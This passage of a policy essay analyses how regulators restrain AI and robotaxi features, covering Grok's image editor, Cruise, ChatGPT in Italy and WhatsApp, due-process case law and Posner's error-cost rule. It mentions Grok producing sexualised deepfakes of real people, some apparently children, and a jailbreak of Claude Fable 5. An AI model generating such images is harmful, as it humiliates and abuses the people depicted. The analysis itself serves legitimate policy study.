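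A duty to report helps regulators learn about problems early. Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, and UK financial firms must tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Cruise's omissions show that such a duty also needs penalties for incomplete reports.

*Automatic expiry* means an order ends on a fixed date unless the authority renews or replaces it. An open-ended order stays in place if officials do nothing, so the company has to persuade them to act. ESMA had to justify extending its ban three times in a year, while the DMV and the FAA had no such deadline. Restrictions with an expiry date can still last. The FCA made the mini-bond ban permanent after a year, and national bans replaced ESMA's. The regulators may have chosen their targets well, or a temporary ban may make a permanent one more likely because the market has already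 adjusted.

The fourth feature is a *prompt hearing after the order*. It works best for an order against one company, which can explain its own product and correct mistakes of fact. A temporary rule for a whole market affects too many firms to hear each one within weeks, so an expiry date is more practical there. An order against a single AI feature could have both safeguards. For example, a regulator could suspend the feature for 30 days and hear the company within the first ten.

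### Which of these features AI services lack

Most general AI services do not need a regulator's approval before launch. X, for example, did not need permission to add Grok's image editor in the UK, the EU or the US. The US government gets early access to some advanced models, but this is officially voluntary for developers. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but providers of many ordinary chatbots and image tools have no comparable duty.

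Expiry dates and prompt hearings are more common, but practice varies. EU law puts a time limit on some urgent orders, but Italy's order against ChatGPT and the Southeast Asian blocks on Grok had no end date. Unlike California's rules, the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for the hearing that follows an urgent restriction.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency that could license the most capable AI models and revoke those licences. The Cruise case supports the argument that licensing makes fast action possible, though it does not guarantee it. If a regulator had been able to suspend Grok's image editor on the evidence of its public posts, it would not have needed to wait for X's explanation. At the pace of the Waymo restriction, an order would have come on 4 January, six days after the launch date given by CCDH. Applied worldwide, that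 order could have prevented more than 1.3 million sexualised images. At the pace of the Cruise suspension, the order would have come on 20 January, after the surge had ended.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the market in a few companies. A licence is harder to enforce for a model that people have downloaded to their own computers than for a robotaxi, which police can impound, because nobody can easily find every copy of the model. Licensing would work better for a feature on a large platform, where the company controls every use.

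Licensing would also slow down harmless products. California's DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete, and AI companies often change their products faster than that. The state partly avoids this problem by listing which changes need new approval, such as using a new type of road or raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. A law on AI could require approval only for certain functions, such as realistic editing of photographs of real people. But a list made in advance will miss some dangers. A licence would also give officials more influence over speech than a taxi permit does, because people use AI tools to write and make pictures.

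Restricting a product can also make people less safe if the product is better than the alternative. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, a long suspension of the whole service could cause more injuries than it prevents, because many passengers would travel in cars driven by people instead. This is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and review them early, but it applies much less to a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers.

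Time limits on orders and prompt hearings are much easier to justify adding to AI law than general licensing, because they impose little burden and protect companies as well as users. A company might try to wait out a short order, but the authority could renew it if the danger remained. Reporting duties are also easier to justify than licences, since they don't delay a launch. Licensing makes most sense for the few functions where the harm is likely to be severe and irreversible.

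## What the cases show about speed and due process

In the ten episodes below, the first restraint came between three and 237 days after the harm began. Some episodes involved several authorities. In the table, "order" means a binding decision that limited the feature, so it excludes demands for documents.

| Case | Harm began | First official contact | First restraint | First binding order | Final decision | Was the company heard before the order? |
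|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, US | 9 June 2026 | Before launch | 12 June, by order (3 days) | 12 June 2026 | None; controls ended 30 June | By phone only |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | 26 June 2024 | Not known | 2 July, by order (6 days) | 2 July 2024 | None; suspension ended 30 August | No |
| Waymo, California | 5 November 2026 | Not known | 11 November, by order (6 days) | 11 November 2026 | None yet | Not known |
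| TikTok Lite, EU | April 2024 | 17 April 2024 | 24 April, by TikTok (7–23 days) | 5 August 2024 (commitments) | 5 August 2024 | It had two days to oppose a suspension |
| Grok images, UK | 29 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 | About 9 January, by X (11 days) | None | None yet | No order |
| Grok images, EU | Same | 8 January 2026 | Same | None | None yet | No order |
| Grok images, Indonesia | Same | 10 January 2026 | Same | 10 January 2026 | None; block ended from 1 February | No |
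| Grok images, Malaysia | Same | 3 January 2026 | Same | 11 January 2026 | None; block ended 23 January | In writing |
| Grok images, Philippines | Same | Not known | Same | 16 January 2026 | None; block ended 21 January | Informally |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 10 January 2025 | 28 January 2025 | 30 January, by order (20 days) | 30 January 2025 | None known | In writing |
| Cruise, California | 2 October 2023 | 3 October 2023 | 24 October, by order (22 days) | 24 October 2023 | None | No |
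| WhatsApp, Italy | 15 October 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 22 December, by order (68 days) | 22 December 2025 | None known | In writing and at a hearing |
| X's posts as training data, Ireland | 7 May 2024 | Not known | 8 August, by X (93 days) | None | September 2024 (permanent undertaking) | No order |
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 November 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 30 March, by order (120 days) | 30 March 2023 | 2 November 2024; annulled in 2026 | No |
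| WhatsApp, EU | 15 October 2025 | By 4 December 2025 | 9 June 2026, by order (237 days) | 9 June 2026 | None yet | In writing and at a hearing |

The start dates are the least certain part of the table. The count for ChatGPT starts at launch, but if it started at the data breach, Italy's order would have taken ten days instead of 120. Nobody has shown that Fable 5 caused any harm, so its count starts at release. Officials may also have phoned or privately warned a company before the first contact on record. For WhatsApp in the EU, the table does not count Meta's March 2026 offer of paid access as a restraint, because the Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban.

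These are prominent cases, not a random sample. A case becomes well known because the harm was large or because an authority did something dramatic. The table probably omits cases where a company quietly fixed a feature after one call from a regulator, which makes companies look less cooperative than they are. It probably also omits problems that regulators never noticed, which makes authorities look faster than they are. Five of the rows concern the same feature, so they are not independent evidence.

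### Whether companies act before an order

In three of the ten episodes (TikTok Lite, Grok's images and X's use of posts as training data), the company acted under threat, before any order. In the other seven, the order came first. Including cases that were resolved quietly would probably raise the share in which the company acted first. For example, Meta paused its European training plans in 2024 after talks with the Irish regulator, before any harm had begun.

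A specific order may change a company's behavior more than criticism or the prospect of later legal costs. TikTok and, in the Irish case, X each faced a specific order, and each gave the authority most of what it wanted. Over Grok's images, X faced criticism from many governments but no public proposal to suspend the feature, and it chose partial fixes. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing. Sexual deepfakes were still on Grok's website in June, so the prospect of large legal costs had evidently not produced a complete fix. Three cases can't settle the question, and the image editor was probably worth more to its owner than a voucher scheme was to TikTok.

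### What the fastest orders had in common

Eight orders came within 22 days of the start of the harm. Only two of them, against Cruise and Waymo, relied on a licence. Most of the others rested on facts that officials could see, such as Meta's published privacy policy in Brazil or Grok's public replies. For the US letter about Fable 5, the Commerce Department only had to state a risk. In the slow cases, regulators needed facts that were harder to get, such as Meta's dominance of a market or X's internal precautions.

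A licence helps, but already having enough evidence to meet the legal test seems to matter more. This reasoning may be circular, because a breach looks easy to prove once an authority has acted on it quickly. ChatGPT is also a counterexample. Anyone could have noticed on the first day that OpenAI did not check users' ages, yet the Garante took four months to act because it had not been looking.

Skipping the hearing could also explain why some authorities acted quickly. Of the eight companies or services concerned, only DeepSeek and X in Malaysia are known to have replied in writing before the authority acted, and those exchanges took two and eight days. The two orders that followed a full hearing took 68 and 237 days. Skipping a formal hearing therefore saves weeks, but allowing a short written reply adds very little time.

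The EU's new ban on nudification tools should make some breaches easier to prove. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that offers the first few pictures free to anyone with an email address. An investigator could test such a site in minutes.

### Whether any order could have caught the surge

In the Grok case, X had already limited the feature, and nearly all of the estimated 3.0 million sexualised images already existed, before Indonesia issued the first binding order anywhere. The pattern is clear in this case, but no other case has daily counts of a harm that peaked early.

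If a regulator had acted within three days, as happened with the Fable letter, it would have issued an order on 1 January, and a worldwide order could have prevented at least two-thirds of the images. But no government is known to have contacted X about the surge before India did on 2 January. To act that quickly, a regulator with emergency powers would also have needed someone monitoring the platform over the New Year holiday.

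In the Cruise case, the injury happened in a few seconds, so no order could have prevented it, but the suspension protected other pedestrians. In the WhatsApp case, the harm was still growing when the authorities issued both orders. They therefore had time to hold hearings, although 237 days was a long time to let the harm grow.

### When US law allows action before a hearing

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process, but it does not specify when a hearing must take place. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) set out the test that American courts still use. The government wanted to stop Eldridge's disability benefits. Officials had sent him their reasons and invited a written reply, but he could get a full hearing only after the payments ended. If he won, he would receive the missed payments. The Supreme Court held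 that this procedure satisfied due process.

Under the test, a court weighs three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the procedure leads to a mistake, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to an AI company in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In February and March, the government had labelled Anthropic a national security risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The company had no notice of the case against it and no chance to reply. This dispute was separate from the later one over Fable 5.

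The court found a serious risk of error because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. The Pentagon's memorandum warned that Anthropic could switch off or alter its model during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The company could have explained this in a letter. The government had also shown no need for urgency. The court contrasted the case with freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, where advance notice would let the group move it. Without such a reason, officials had to disclose their unclassified evidence and let Anthropic answer, at least in writing.

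Urgency was easier to justify in the first few days of the June letter about Fable 5, because officials had just learned of a jailbreak. The court's reasoning suggests that after those first days, officials should have shown Anthropic their evidence and considered its written answer.

California's suspension of Cruise probably fits the test well. People's lives were at risk, the video was hard to misread, and a hearing was available within weeks. Powell also cites an earlier ruling that a state must hold a hearing before it revokes a driver's licence, but can limit the hearing to whether the driver was probably at fault. An authority could treat an AI feature the same way, with a short exchange about the main facts first and the full argument later.

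### The right to be heard in the EU

EU law starts from a stricter rule, that an authority must hear a company before deciding against it. In *Kamino International Logistics* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a demand for unpaid customs duties that officials had sent without hearing the company. The court held that a chance to object afterwards did not cure this unless the company could also get the demand suspended in the meantime. It added that a judge may annul the decision only if a hearing might have changed the result.

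Real emergencies are an exception. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned broadcasts by RT France, a Russian state-funded channel. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the EU did not have to hear the channel first, because delay could have made the ban useless. The EU still had to give reasons that the channel could challenge. The court also took into account that the ban was temporary and reversible.

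Italy's order against ChatGPT fits this exception poorly. Giving OpenAI a few days' notice would not have made the order useless, and the order stayed in force for more than three weeks after the Garante heard OpenAI. A court might still have upheld it under the second part of *Kamino*, since OpenAI could hardly have denied that it had no age check.

The AI Act writes the exception into EU law for AI models by borrowing the hearing rules in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). If the ordinary period of ten working days under those rules had applied to Grok from 5 January, it would have ended on 19 January, after both of X's restrictions.

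### Human rights limits on blocking

When an authority blocks a whole service, it also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Russia's telecoms regulator blocked an IP address in 2012 to stop people reading folk tales about cannabis. The block also cut off Vladimir Kharitonov's news site about electronic books, which shared the address. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), ruled that the block violated his freedom of expression. It called blocking a whole website an extreme measure, comparable to banning a newspaper, and said a block must strictly target the illegal content.

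The court criticised Russian law for lacking four safeguards: advance notice, approval by an independent body, a check for side effects, and access to the reasons. One group that took part in the case calculated that 97% of the 6.5 million internet resources blocked in Russia by June 2017 were, like Kharitonov's site, not the intended target. Voorhoof (2020), in *ECtHR*, describes a related case in which a site owner deleted the offending book but Russian courts refused to lift the block. An order therefore also needs to give the company a clear way to end it.

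France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has ruled on a case closer to Grok. The government blocked TikTok in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia during deadly riots, from 14 to 29 May 2024 according to heise's *Without a law*. The Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* explains that such a block can be lawful even without a specific statute, but only if it is essential, no less restrictive technical measure is immediately available, and it lasts only until officials can put such a measure in place. The court found the riots serious enough to meet the first condition, but it ruled the block unlawful because the government set no time limit and did not tie it to the search for an alternative, such as restricting certain functions of the app.

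Under these rulings, an order against one feature is easier to justify than a block. If Ofcom had asked a court to block X throughout the UK, the court would have had to consider why restricting image editing would not be enough. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, but their blocks would have been hard to justify under it. No independent body approved the blocks in advance, and they cut off all lawful uses of Grok on its own website. In the governments' favour, they left the rest of X alone, and an international declaration quoted in the Kharitonov judgment lists protecting children from sexual abuse as a possible justification for blocking.

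### A rule for deciding when to act

An authority will sometimes be wrong whether it acts early or waits. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a dispute over surgical staplers, Judge Posner (1986) proposed that a judge should grant a temporary order only if the chance that refusing it is wrong, multiplied by the harm that mistake would cause, exceeds the chance that granting it is wrong, multiplied by the harm that mistake would cause.

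The same reasoning works for a regulator deciding about a feature. Let p be the probability that the feature is unlawful and harmful, h the harm that an order would prevent each day if it is, and c the daily cost of restraining it if it is not. Waiting a day has an expected cost of p × h. Restraining the feature for a day has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. The authority should act when the first is larger:

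p × h > (1 − p) × c

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × h gives:

p / (1 − p) > c / h

If h is ten times c, the right-hand side is 0.1 and the threshold for p is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If h and c are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful restraint is four times as bad as the harm, the threshold is 80%.

This helps explain the dispute about legal tests. Ofcom can get an interim court order only if a breach is "likely". If "likely" means a probability above 50%, that threshold is right only when a mistaken order would do as much damage as a correct one would prevent. Most of us would consider fake nudes of real people much more harmful than losing an image editor for a week. Griffiths suggested a lower test, "grounds to suspect", which is closer to the threshold the rule gives for such cases.

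The threshold is also lower for well-targeted orders. Suppose again that the harm is ten times the cost. If a website block stops only a fifth of the abuse, h falls to twice c and the threshold rises to 33%. If restricting only the editing of photographs of people would instead stop all the abuse at a fifth of the cost, the threshold falls to 2%.

The case for acting quickly against Grok was clear by the first days of January, since its pictures were public and some appeared to show children. Regulators held back because they needed time and the evidence their laws required, not because the harms of acting and waiting were closely balanced. Vergnolle asks what we can expect with more contested content if regulators cannot enforce the law effectively in a case like this.

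### What the rule leaves out

Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking, not as a new legal standard, and admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on the factors. Regulators also have no common unit for comparing the harm of a humiliating picture with the loss of an editing tool. They still have to make a value judgement, but using the formula forces them to make it openly.

The rule treats h as constant, but harm can fall. Suppose h starts at ten times c and halves every three days. After nine days it is only 1.25 times c, and the confidence needed to justify restraint has risen from 9% to 44%. An authority that is 30% confident should restrain the feature on the first day but not on the ninth. It should therefore apply the rule to the harm it expects when the order takes effect, not the harm that prompted the case. If a feature is still spreading, the same reasoning favours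 acting sooner.

Officials under pressure from ministers and the press may overestimate both p and h, while the company has an incentive to understate them. The errors can be large, as early estimates of Grok's output differed more than a hundredfold. If officials think the harm is ten times the cost when it is really a tenth, they will use a threshold of 9% when it should be 91%. Low thresholds also produce many mistakes even when the estimates are right. An authority that restrained a hundred features, each with a 10% chance of being unlawful and harmful, would wrongly restrain about 90 of them. Each decision might be sensible on its own, but companies and courts would probably soon stop trusting the authority.

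The rule assumes that officials want to reduce harm. A government that wants to punish a critic may count the damage to the company as a benefit. In the Pentagon case, the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A few days before calling the company a security risk, the defence secretary had proposed using a law that would treat it as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it after the designation. But in April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the designation while a parallel case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

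Posner would add harm to third parties to whichever side of the formula it belongs on, so c should include what users lose when they cannot publish or read. Some of that loss is hard to see, because people who expect a block may never write anything. Under the human rights rulings, a broad block that would prevent more harm than it causes can still be unlawful if a narrower measure would work.

### What each safeguard costs in time

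Most safeguards do not slow the first order at all, because they limit what happens afterwards.

| Safeguard | Time added before the order | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | None, or a few days to learn how the feature works | Leaves lawful uses alone | Users may find another route to the same result |
| Expiry date | None | Makes officials justify an extension | The company may wait it out |
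| Prompt review afterwards | None | Ends mistaken orders early | Reviewers may defer to the authority |
| Published reasons | Hours, for a short statement | Lets others test the decision | Some evidence must stay secret |
| Compensation | None | Repays some of the cost of a mistake | Losses are hard to measure |
| Short written reply first | 1–2 days | Corrects simple mistakes of fact | Too short for a complex dispute |
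| Full hearing first | Weeks or months | Tests the evidence best | Early harm continues meanwhile |

*Prompt review* may be the most valuable of these. Suppose p is 30%, h is ten times c, and the company can settle the question with an answer that takes two days to prepare. If the authority waits for the answer, the expected harm is 0.3 × 2 × 10c, or 6c. If it restrains the feature for 30 days without hearing from the company, the expected loss from a mistaken restraint is 0.7 × 30c, or 21c. If it restrains the feature at once and decides again after two days, that loss falls to 0.7 × 2c, or 1.4c. Acting first has the lowest expected loss here, but only if the authority considers the company's answer soon afterwards. If the answer would take months to check, as with WhatsApp, review after two days would achieve little.

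Courts can rarely provide review that quickly. Even under a special fast procedure, the EU court took four months and 19 days to decide RT France's case, and its judgment came four days before the original ban was due to expire. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) was faster and halted the government's measures against Anthropic 27 days after the first of them. The first review should therefore come from officials who did not make the order, with a court available later.

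Review can also be quick but weak. According to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, a judge refused an urgent request to suspend the New Caledonia block while it was in force, partly because the government had promised to end it once order returned. The Conseil d'État ruled the block unlawful in April 2025, about ten months after it had ended. A fixed expiry date would have protected users better than that promise, and the government could have added one to the order with almost no delay.

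A narrow restriction, such as one on a single function, can save time because the authority has less to justify. It works best when the company can separate what is restricted from the rest of its service. X could do this with image editing, but Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish foreign users from Americans.

Regulators can publish their reasons before the full decision. The Commission took 133 days to publish its complete WhatsApp order, but it announced the main grounds on the first day. A page giving the legal basis, the main facts and the conditions for lifting the order would be enough at first. Officials can withhold security details, although in the Pentagon case the government later filed its whole record in public, which suggests that secrecy had not been necessary.

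Compensation is the least developed safeguard for orders against AI features. In the stapler case, the company that won the temporary order had to post a $5 million bond, from which the other side could claim damages if the order proved wrong. A regulator could similarly promise to repay proven losses up to a fixed limit. This would discourage careless orders, but it could also discourage justified ones against the largest companies, whose losses might exceed the regulator's budget. It would not help users who lose a service, and Posner points out that the money may arrive too late to save a struggling firm. A capped scheme with quick interim payments for small companies would meet some of these objections, and a public authority could afford it.
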